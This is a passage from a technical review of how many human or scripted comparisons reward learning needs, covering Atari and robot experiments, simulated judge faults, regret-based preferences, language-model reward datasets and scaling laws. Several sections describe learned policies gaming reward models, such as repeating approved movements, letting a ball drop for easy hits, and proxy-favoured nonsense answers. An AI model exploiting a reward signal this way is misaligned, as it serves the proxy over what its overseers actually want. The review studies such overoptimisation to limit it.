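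The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The researchers assumed that a person gives 750 labels an hour, so the full schedule would take about nine hours. A script gave the labels in most runs, but contractors gave them in one set-up, on the 6,800-label and 3,400-label schedules.

Agents trained on people's labels beat those trained on the script's only in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about equally well in the rest. In the 2017 study, people's labels had won in Enduro and failed in Qbert, but both games were now roughly even. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the learning algorithm had changed and the policy now began with demonstrations. But a finding that people outperform the script in a game applies to a whole training set-up, and it is based on very few runs.

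### Four ways to fail, and how hints became traps

A policy trained on comparisons can score badly for four reasons, which Ibarz and colleagues tried to separate:

- The reward model fits the labels poorly.
- The policy fails to earn what the reward model offers.
- The judge mislabels clips by accident.
- The judge wants something other than what the game rewards.

With a scripted judge, only the first two can occur. To check the fit, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the true one over stretches of play. With scripted labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, so poor fit was not the main problem. The researchers then flipped scripted labels at various rates to imitate accidental mislabeling. Errors at the contractors' rate, between 5% and 10%, made little difference in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and a few wrong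 labels can outweigh the right ones.

Some problems came from deliberate choices by the contractors. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but their labels show that they were also trying to teach. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game itself doesn't punish death, and the policy learned to do very little. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

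In the games that need exploration, the judges preferred clips in which the character seemed to be heading somewhere useful. The researchers had expected this to help, but it produced what they call "reward pits", in which the policy repeats the approved movement and makes no progress. A reward model gives reward for a movement every time it occurs, so a policy can collect more by repeating a promising step than by going on to the next one.

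Hints of the same kind had worked for Ant and Enduro. The difference is probably whether a policy can collect the hinted reward without making progress. A robot that walks well stays upright the whole time, and a car can't keep gaining on others without eventually passing them, but a character can walk towards a door for ever. Whoever writes the judges' instructions can check for this problem in advance by imagining a policy that does only what the hint rewards.

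More labels helped in at least one of these cases, Pong. A script could teach the game with very few labels, while the policy trained by people improved considerably between 3,400 and 6,800 labels. Extra comparisons therefore reduced some of the human shortfall, even though the judges' priorities differed from the game's.

### Training a new policy on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from their most successful run in each game, froze it so that no new labels could correct it, and trained a new policy on it. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a fixed reward model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, it found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but the game did not, and the predicted reward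 rose during training while the game score collapsed.

This is overoptimisation. Labelling errors did not cause it, because the labels came from a script that made none. During ordinary training, the judge sees such behaviour as soon as the policy adopts it and marks it down, but nobody does this once the reward model is frozen. The earlier study found something similar in Pong, where a policy trained only on labels from the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

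Label counts from this kind of experiment therefore apply to one policy that trains alongside its judge. The same labels may be far too few for a reward model that others can safely use to train new policies. The number of comparisons needed for a set that is collected once and reused has to be worked out separately.

### Whether harder tasks needed more comparisons

The two studies used 700 comparisons for a robot task and 3,300 or more for a game, but this difference doesn't establish that games need more. The researchers chose the numbers in advance and gave every task in a group the same amount, so the pole-balancing cart received as many human labels as Ant. Neither study looked for the smallest number that would work. The reward model's task also differed between the groups. It received the robots' positions and speeds directly, and the true reward was at most a quadratic function of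 them, whereas in the games it first had to learn to interpret images.

In the games, the difficulty often had little to do with how complicated the goal was. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, policies made no progress from comparisons alone, even with 6,800 labels from a perfect scripted judge. The policies never reached anything worth rewarding, so nearly all the clips were equally bad and the judge called them ties. Demonstrations solved much of this problem. In Qbert, a policy with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations, because it didn't have to find good play by itself.

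The learning algorithm mattered just as much. Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores with those of 2017, using scripted labels and no demonstrations in both cases:

| Game | 2017 algorithm, 5,500 labels | 2018 algorithm, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

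In Enduro, play went from hopeless to good with only slightly more labels. Halving the labels from 6,800 to 3,400 raised the 2018 score in Qbert from 5,800 to 7,800 but lowered it in Breakout from 100 to 40. Variation this large can hide any effect the goal's complexity may have.

Seaquest is the clearest case of a difficult goal. A submarine earns points for shooting enemies and for collecting divers and bringing them to the surface. The policy never learned to surface, partly because comparisons didn't show how much more the divers were worth. A judge who always picks the clip with more points gives the same answer whether the scores are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. To learn the size of the gap, the reward model needs comparisons with clips whose scores fall in between.

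The number of comparisons needed also depends on clip length, so a label count is incomplete without it. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons if judges had seen single frames. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Judges needed a roughly fixed time to understand a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which this proportional growth held.

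Experiments that remove exploration give better evidence on complexity. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained policies from fixed recordings that already contained some good behaviour. To match training on the true reward, a standard method needed roughly 50 to 100 scripted comparisons for hopping and walking robots, and about 1,000 for a robot arm that opens doors and drawers. The reward model received positions rather than images in both groups, so vision doesn't explain the difference.

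A 2021 benchmark shows a similar ratio when the policy does have to explore. It allowed 500 to 2,000 comparisons for walking robots and 10,000 to 20,000 for a robot arm, though these are chosen budgets, not measured minimums. Handling objects thus seems to take at least ten times as many comparisons as walking. None of these studies changed the reward while keeping the robot's body, the data and the learning method fixed, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the goal.

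### Giving scripted judges human faults

That benchmark was an attempt to replace the perfect script with something closer to a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a scripted judge with adjustable faults. It first adds up the rewards in each clip of $H$ steps, with a weight that can favour the end of the clip:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

It then multiplies the difference between the two totals by a reliability number $\beta$ and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. A very large $\beta$ gives a judge who always picks the higher total. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time:

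| Judge | Setting |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the higher total |
| Random | $\beta = 1$, so close pairs often go the wrong way |
| Careless | Flips 10% of its answers |
| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$, so late rewards count more |
| Undecided | Calls a tie when the totals are close |
| Selective | Skips the pair when both clips are poor |

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step has less than 1% of the last step's weight. For the undecided judge, "close" means the totals differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a clip of that length. The threshold for a poor clip is set the same way, so both thresholds rise as the policy improves.

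Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs of each combination. Wrong answers, from either the random or the careless judge, often made the policies much worse. Ties and skipped pairs did not cause this harm, and on the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, they led to better policies than perfect labels did. A perfect judge must choose a winner even when two clips differ by a trivial amount, and the reward model is then trained to fit that difference. This is a good reason to offer "tie" and "can't tell" buttons in an experiment with people.

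The damage from the careless judge is harder to reconcile with the earlier game results, in which error rates of 5% to 10% usually mattered little. The tasks and algorithms differ, so error tolerance in one setting may not hold in another. Lee and colleagues also tried the usual remedy, fitting the reward model on the assumption that some answers are random, but it barely helped.

Researchers still use these faults to make scripted experiments more credible. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds them at two strengths, which change 16% and 28% of the labels. But Lee and colleagues did not fit the settings to records of real people, and they say that perhaps no single fault matches human behaviour exactly. Two sets of human data suggest that the faults leave something out.

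In a simulated task where a robot hand handles a pen, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper treats this as noise. But a judge who guesses on every pair is wrong about half the time, so random errors could push the rate above 50% only by chance in a small sample. If the excess is not due to chance, the judges consistently favored something that the true reward doesn't measure. Training on more of their labels would then make a policy do worse on that reward, and no amount of random error in a simulated judge would reproduce those labels.

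In the second dataset, 50 people gave continuous scores while they watched a policy learn for five or ten minutes. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found that the same person gave very different scores to similar behaviour. They think that expectations rise during training, so a viewer first praises a policy for exploring and later marks it down for not reaching the goal. They therefore turned scores into comparisons only within five-second windows, and counted differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. This evidence is about scores, and direct comparisons may suffer less from the problem because people see both clips together. Two of the judges in the table, the undecided and the selective one, also raise their standards as the policy improves, but this affects only when they call a tie or skip a pair, not which clip they prefer.

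### Judging decisions as well as rewards

All the scripted judges so far add up the reward inside each clip, but people may judge clips differently. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and loses one point for every step it takes. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the scripted score is a tie, but almost any person would prefer the first.

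Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V$ be the total reward that the best policy would still collect from a given situation. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

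At the start, the robot's best possible total is −5. After two steps towards the goal, the best total from there is −3, so the regret is $-5-(-2-3) = 0$. After two steps away, it is −7, so the regret is $-5-(-2-7) = 4$. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with regret in place of reward prefers the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

The two models can also rank the same pair of clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses points within the clip, so a script that counts those points ranks the first higher, while the regret model ranks the second higher. When chance affects the result, regret compares each action with the best available action regardless of the outcome, so buying a lottery ticket remains a bad decision even if the ticket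 wins.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea by collecting human comparisons in a small grid world. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and policies based on regret served their interests better. The researchers also proved that unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows regret always identify a reward with the same best policies as the judge's true reward. This can fail when the judge follows summed reward, for example if the judge never makes a mistake or if each clip contains a single action.

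*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge clips by regret but the program assumes, as most do, that they judge by summed reward. Regret is also a sum over the steps of a clip, and each step adds the amount by which its action falls short of the best one. The program therefore learns these shortfalls and treats them as negative rewards. The best action then scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero immediately, even if the game's own penalty would come much later. This may be one reason human labels sometimes train policies faster than the true reward does.

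The regret model's weakness is that it requires judges to recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues accept that judges who lack expertise will be less able to do this. *SP3O* (2026) offers a compromise in which the judge only has to predict how the policy being evaluated would continue after the clip. This demands less than knowing what the best policy would do, and a judge can learn it by watching.

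People's choices also depend on how they are asked to compare clips. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move judges towards either a regret model or a summed-reward model without changing what they valued. Showing people the calculated regret or summed reward of each clip worked well, but it requires knowing the reward in advance. Training people to use one model also worked, but the effect disappeared when they had to apply the training to a new task, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question helped too, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

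The 2017 contractors had in effect received such a wording, because their instructions were to consider only events they saw in the clip and to ignore how the policy had got there, which favours summed reward. This probably made them answer more like the script. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite findings that people change their answers when they think they are training a system, as the contractors in the 2018 game experiments seem to have done.

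The choice between the regret and summed-reward models matters most with short clips. If two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, both models give the same preference. A script could judge by regret, but computing $V$ requires solving the task first. The choice matters less for language models that give a single answer, because the whole answer counts as one decision. It may matter more as they take on longer tasks, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) already uses regret to train them.

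### Recent paired results

A direct test trains the same method on the same task twice, once with scripted labels and once with human ones. Luu and colleagues did this for seven sets of recordings. Their method starts from very few comparisons, ten in the main experiments, and uses a video model to extend them to thousands of similar pairs. For the walking robots, the human labels came from an earlier public dataset. For the arm, four people without a background in robotics provided them. The study also reports what a policy learns when every reward is zero, and this shows how much the labels could have contributed:

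| Recordings | All rewards zero | True reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert | 53.6 | 104.5 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, early training | 19.4 | 72.6 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, half expert | 100.7 | 109.9 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Arm: open door | 59.6 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Arm: open drawer | 61.0 | 83.2 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Arm: slide plate | 38.4 | 56.0 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
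| Arm: sweep into hole | 46.6 | 65.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

A policy with no reward information averages 54.2, and using the true reward raises the average by 27 points. Scripted labels averaged 78.6, recovering 89% of that gain, and human labels averaged 75.5, recovering 78%. Most of the difference between them comes from one row, the half-expert walker. Without it, the averages are 73.7 for scripted labels and 72.9 for human labels.

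On that walker, policies trained on human labels scored 17 points below those trained on scripted labels and 10 points below those trained with zero reward. Half of the recordings show an expert, so a policy that only imitates them does well, and labels can do more harm than good. Results varied by about 7 points across the five runs, so the 17-point gap is probably real, but the 10-point gap is less certain. The method may also have magnified human mistakes, since it extends the pattern in a few labels to thousands of other pairs.

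The table and the average leave out an eighth dataset, recordings of the hopping robot early in training, on which people were clearly better judges than the script. Luu and colleagues found that scripted labels were ineffective there with every method they tried, even in large numbers, and used human labels in their main results instead.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) made a similar comparison with eight people who rated whole stretches of behaviour instead of comparing pairs. They often gave different ratings to behaviour with nearly the same true reward, which never happens with simulated ratings, but policies trained on their ratings performed almost as well as those trained on simulated ones.

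## How results improve with more comparisons in language models

Unlike a simulated robot's task, a summary or a piece of advice has no built-in score, so studies of language models measure the benefit of extra comparisons in two ways. The easier way is to check how often the reward model picks the same winner as the judge on pairs held back from training. The more informative way is to train a policy on the reward model and judge the policy's answers. Most published results on dataset size use the easier measure, but a gain on it does not always lead to a better policy.

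### How large the datasets are

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They asked people to choose between summaries from their models and summaries written by the posts' own authors. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries won 43%. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A reward model with between 70% and 80% accuracy therefore predicts a careful person's choice about as well as another careful person would, at least for summaries.

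To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) had about 40 contractors rank several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, so the set amounts to roughly 200,000 comparisons if four was typical. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. People who had contributed no training labels preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned its own labelers' tastes.

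Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages, according to Lambert. Public information has been scarce since then. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open-model developer has released its full human preference data along with its collection methods. The largest recent human datasets released for models are in Nvidia's HelpSteer series, one of which, HelpSteer2, has only about 7,000 comparisons.

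The largest public datasets are several hundred times larger than those of 2020, but most of the growth comes from forum votes and machine labels rather than from people hired to compare answers. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by treating the answer with more net votes as the winner. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public collections and kept 26 million. People verified fewer than 500,000 of them, and programs selected the rest.

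### What more data does for the reward model

The simplest published rule comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives an approximate formula for accuracy on comparisons of helpfulness, where $P$ is the number of parameters in the reward model and $D$ the number of comparisons:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

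If the logarithms are natural, doubling the comparisons adds about 1 percentage point, and ten times as many add 3.5 points. A reward model ten times larger adds only 1.6 points. Going from 72% to 75% by adding comparisons alone would take about 590,000 of them instead of 80,000. The formula fits one dataset, however. On the Reddit summaries, the researchers saw an abrupt change between reward models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and could not find a simple rule.

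More data also helps with some kinds of judgement and not others. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on their dataset of forum votes and tested them throughout training. All three steadily improved at spotting answers that looked good but contained planted errors or missed the question. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code, the largest model improved throughout, while the smallest did not improve. On tests of subjective preference, where people or GPT-4 had picked the better answer, none of the models improved with more data.

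Style explains part of this. Early in training, the reward model was right about 82% of the time when the longer answer was better, but only 57% of the time when the shorter one was. Further training improved its accuracy when the shorter answer was better and left the rest about the same, so the model came to rely less on length. Many subjective tests reward length and formatting, which puts such a model at a disadvantage. When Wang and colleagues corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still did not help, and they could not fully explain why.

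The source of the pairs can matter more than their number. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, it scored 84% with pairs from Stack Exchange, 77% with Reddit and 69% with Quora. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to their starting set barely improved performance. When they used human labels, language models and earlier reward models to filter out doubtful pairs, performance rose steadily as they added more. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 290,000 filtered pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

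Many of the rejected pairs seem to have been mislabelled. When Liu and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in these pairs and put them back, the reward model improved further.

### Whether the policy improves too

Liu and colleagues also trained policies on several of their reward models. The table sets each reward model's average over seven benchmarks beside the average score of the resulting policies on four automated tests of answer quality:

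| Reward model | Reward-model score | Policy from Llama-3.1-8B | Policy from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier version, 8 billion | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier version, 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New version, 4 billion | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New version, 8 billion | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models generally produced better policies, but the policies improved by less than the reward models did. Between the two 8-billion-parameter reward models, the reward-model score rose by 16.7 points, while the policy scores rose by 9.3 and 6.4. The weakest reward model left the Llama policy slightly worse than imitation alone did. The reward models also differ in more than the number of comparisons used to train them, so the table cannot show how much extra labels improve a policy. A single benchmark is also an unreliable measure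 of a reward model's quality. Across 31 open reward models, an increase in RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably come with better results on newer tests.

Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the amount of data. They generated 256 answers to each prompt and used reward models from different points in training to choose the best. On Arena Hard, a test in which a language model judges answers partly on whether they are concise, the chosen answers kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. But on AlpacaEval, whose judge tends to favour longer answers, the largest reward model did best after only 600,000 pairs. When they later trained policies by reinforcement learning, they compared only reward models trained with and without the forum data. The forum data raised the coding score from 56.6 to 64.5 and the Arena Hard score from 91.1 to 93.1.

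When a policy is being trained, "more data" can also mean more training prompts, which need no human labels. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested the two kinds of data separately. When they trained a policy with 9 billion parameters on more than 200,000 prompts, its reward kept rising, but its results in mathematics and coding improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that results declined when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

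More training data for the reward model helped. Hou and colleagues varied the number of mathematics questions, up to 11,000, and the number of solutions per question. Increasing either improved the answers that the reward model picked from 4 or 64 candidates. For the same total number of solutions, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. For example, it is better to label 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions than 40 to each of 1,375. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence about matters of taste. On general chat, the larger of two reward models produced worse policies than the smaller one, perhaps because it had learned the noise in people's preferences.

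### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens once a policy starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which accuracy on held-back pairs does not show. They used their gold reward model in place of people and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

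One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also scored it highly. Of 100 answers, the proxy scored a confused sentence about tornadoes highest. Its proxy score was almost four times that of "A sponge", but the gold model scored it below the policy's average answer.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score is then

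$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors take over. For best-of-n sampling, the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for instance, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25, and it is back to zero at a divergence of 25. Halving $\beta$ would double the best gain and move the peak to 25.

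Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and used it to successfully predict results for up to 60,000. In their experiments, larger proxy reward models mainly reduced $\beta$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score.

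Random error in the proxy explains only part of the gap between the two scores. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. Such noise slows the rise of the gold score but cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training set. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that set, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps.

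Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a divergence limit for stopping one method does not apply to the other. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It made the policy settle at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

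### What happened when the number of comparisons changed

Gao and colleagues also trained proxies on datasets of different sizes. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that, all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation.

New comparisons improved the reward model more than extra passes through the same ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as four passes through 2,000, lowered it to 0.655. The policy's gold score followed the same pattern.

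The threshold of 2,000 comparisons probably does not apply in general. Gao and colleagues say that some of their unpublished results contradict the finding that larger models need as many comparisons as smaller ones to get past it. In a more recent experiment with newer models, results improved smoothly from 600 comparisons upwards.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-back pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. If so, this loss is an easy way to judge whether another batch of labels has helped. But they found no clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the number of comparisons, so developers can't use their curves to work out how far to optimise with a dataset of a given size.

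### The square-root-logarithm law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a rule. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Moving the policy further does not increase true reward when $\log M$ is smaller than $K$, and adding comparisons does not increase it when $K$ is smaller.

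The proof uses a very simple picture of the problem. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of all other answers. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability $p$. The experimenter chooses $M$ pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards or which answers will be suitable. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards either, so its answers are average. The number of comparisons then limits the gain as follows:

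1. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. On average, at most $2pM$ of these suit the prompt.
2. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of $Z$, the amount by which the best suitable answer among those compared beats the mean. If none beats it, $Z$ is zero.
3. For any positive number $t$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t \times \text{excess}}$ over the suitable compared answers, where the excess is an answer's reward minus the mean. For a normal distribution, each term in the sum averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The average of $e^{tZ}$ is therefore at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$.
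4. By Jensen's inequality, $e$ raised to the average of $tZ$ is no larger than the average of $e^{tZ}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

5. This holds for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The limit from KL divergence needs only one more fact. If a policy moves a divergence $K$ away from its starting point, a standard inequality guarantees that $t \times \text{gain} \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives the expression in step 4 with $K$ in place of the logarithm, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Both limits apply, and together they give

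$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The argument holds however the reward model or the policy uses the labels, so under its assumptions no algorithm can exceed the ceiling. The ceiling is the same when the judge makes random errors according to the Bradley–Terry model.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a simple procedure comes close to the ceiling. With $M$ comparisons, it takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compares every pair once, and ranks the answers by their share of wins. This ranks 34 answers with 600 comparisons and 774 with 300,000. If every answer suits the prompt, the judge makes no errors and $K$ is unlimited, the top answer is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean with 34 answers and 3.2 with 774. For large datasets, the procedure's gain is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the ceiling.

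### The ceiling in numbers

The table gives the ceiling in standard deviations when KL divergence is not the limit:

| Comparisons | Every answer suits the prompt ($p = 1$) | One answer in 100 suits it ($p = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

At $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by 37%. Doubling the dataset to 600,000 would add only 0.13 standard deviations. When fewer answers are suitable, the ceiling is lower but rises proportionally more, by 84% at $p = 0.01$. Aouad and colleagues use $p$ as a rough measure of how much one can learn about one prompt from comparisons on another. Nobody knows its value for a real dataset, so the table shows how the ceiling grows but can't be used to predict a particular project's results.

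The law differs from the earlier theory, in which four times as many comparisons halve the shortfall, because the two rest on different assumptions. The earlier theory assumes a reward with a fixed number of features. Once the features' weights are known, they apply to every answer, so the policy approaches a definite best score. The new law assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, and that there is always a rarer, better answer to find. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, so the proof describes them loosely at best, and the case for using the law has to rest on experiments.

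### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chats, sampled 600 answers to each, and used the gold model to compare the answers in 300 separate pairs. This gave 300,000 comparisons, and the smallest training set contained 600 of them. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used the proxies to choose among them. The result for each dataset size was the highest average gold score reached at any number of candidates.

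They then fitted several curves to the results for ten dataset sizes. A curve's $R^2$ is the share of the variation it accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. For the smallest proxy and labels without errors, the fits were:

| Gain grows in line with | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, at least over this range. It gives much weaker evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm. When about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's real preference, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, with an $R^2$ of 0.954 against 0.951. When labels had no errors, the square-root form fitted the two larger proxies better, with an $R^2$ of 0.989 and 0.972. The choice matters mainly for extrapolation.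 Another 500-fold increase in data would add as much as the last one did if the plain logarithm is right, but about 77% as much if the square-root form is right.

Every fitted curve also had a free starting level and slope, so the experiment tested the shape of the law, not the ceiling. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8. Under the formula with $p = 1$, divergence would then limit the gains from about 1,500 comparisons onwards, but the measured gains kept growing up to 300,000. The theory explains that growth only if $p$ was below roughly 0.005. Such a low value is plausible for prompts the proxies had never seen, but Aouad and colleagues did not measure $p$.

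The number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased. Hou and colleagues found that new prompts help more than extra answers to old ones, so part of the gain may come from the variety of prompts. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts can expect a smaller improvement than the fitted curve predicts.

The labels in the experiment came from a gold model rather than people, and whether people would produce the same curve depends on how closely that model resembles them. Instead of training a policy, Aouad and colleagues selected among existing answers or reweighted them to imitate the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. The law covers only pairs chosen in advance, not adaptive collection, in which earlier labels determine which pairs to compare next.

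### Deciding when to stop

Optimisation should stop earlier when there are fewer comparisons. Under the law, the useful KL divergence grows with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 units. In best-of-n sampling, that corresponds to about ten times as many candidates. Suppose a pilot with 3,000 comparisons gets its best answers by sampling 50 candidates and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. With 30,000 comparisons, the search for the new best number of candidates could sensibly start around 500. A developer who cuts the labelling budget to a tenth but still samples 500 candidates will probably over-optimise, using extra computing to get worse answers.

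The pilot is necessary because the unknown $p$ shifts the stopping point. It also has to measure something other than the proxy's score, which usually keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Aouad and colleagues could use the gold score to find the peak. With human judges, the developer has to set aside some comparisons to test the policy at several stopping points. If the full run will use reinforcement learning, the pilot has to use it too.

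## Reducing the number of comparisons

Collecting ten times as many comparisons often improves results only modestly, so a developer with a limited budget has good reason to get more out of each one. Doing so involves choosing, in order, what the system starts from, when to collect comparisons, which pairs to show the judge, and how to ask the question.

### Starting from demonstrations or related tasks

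A recording of someone doing the task well contains far more information than the single bit a comparison can give, and training on it lets the policy start from behaviour worth comparing. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, starting from demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, already helped considerably, and half worked about as well as the full set.

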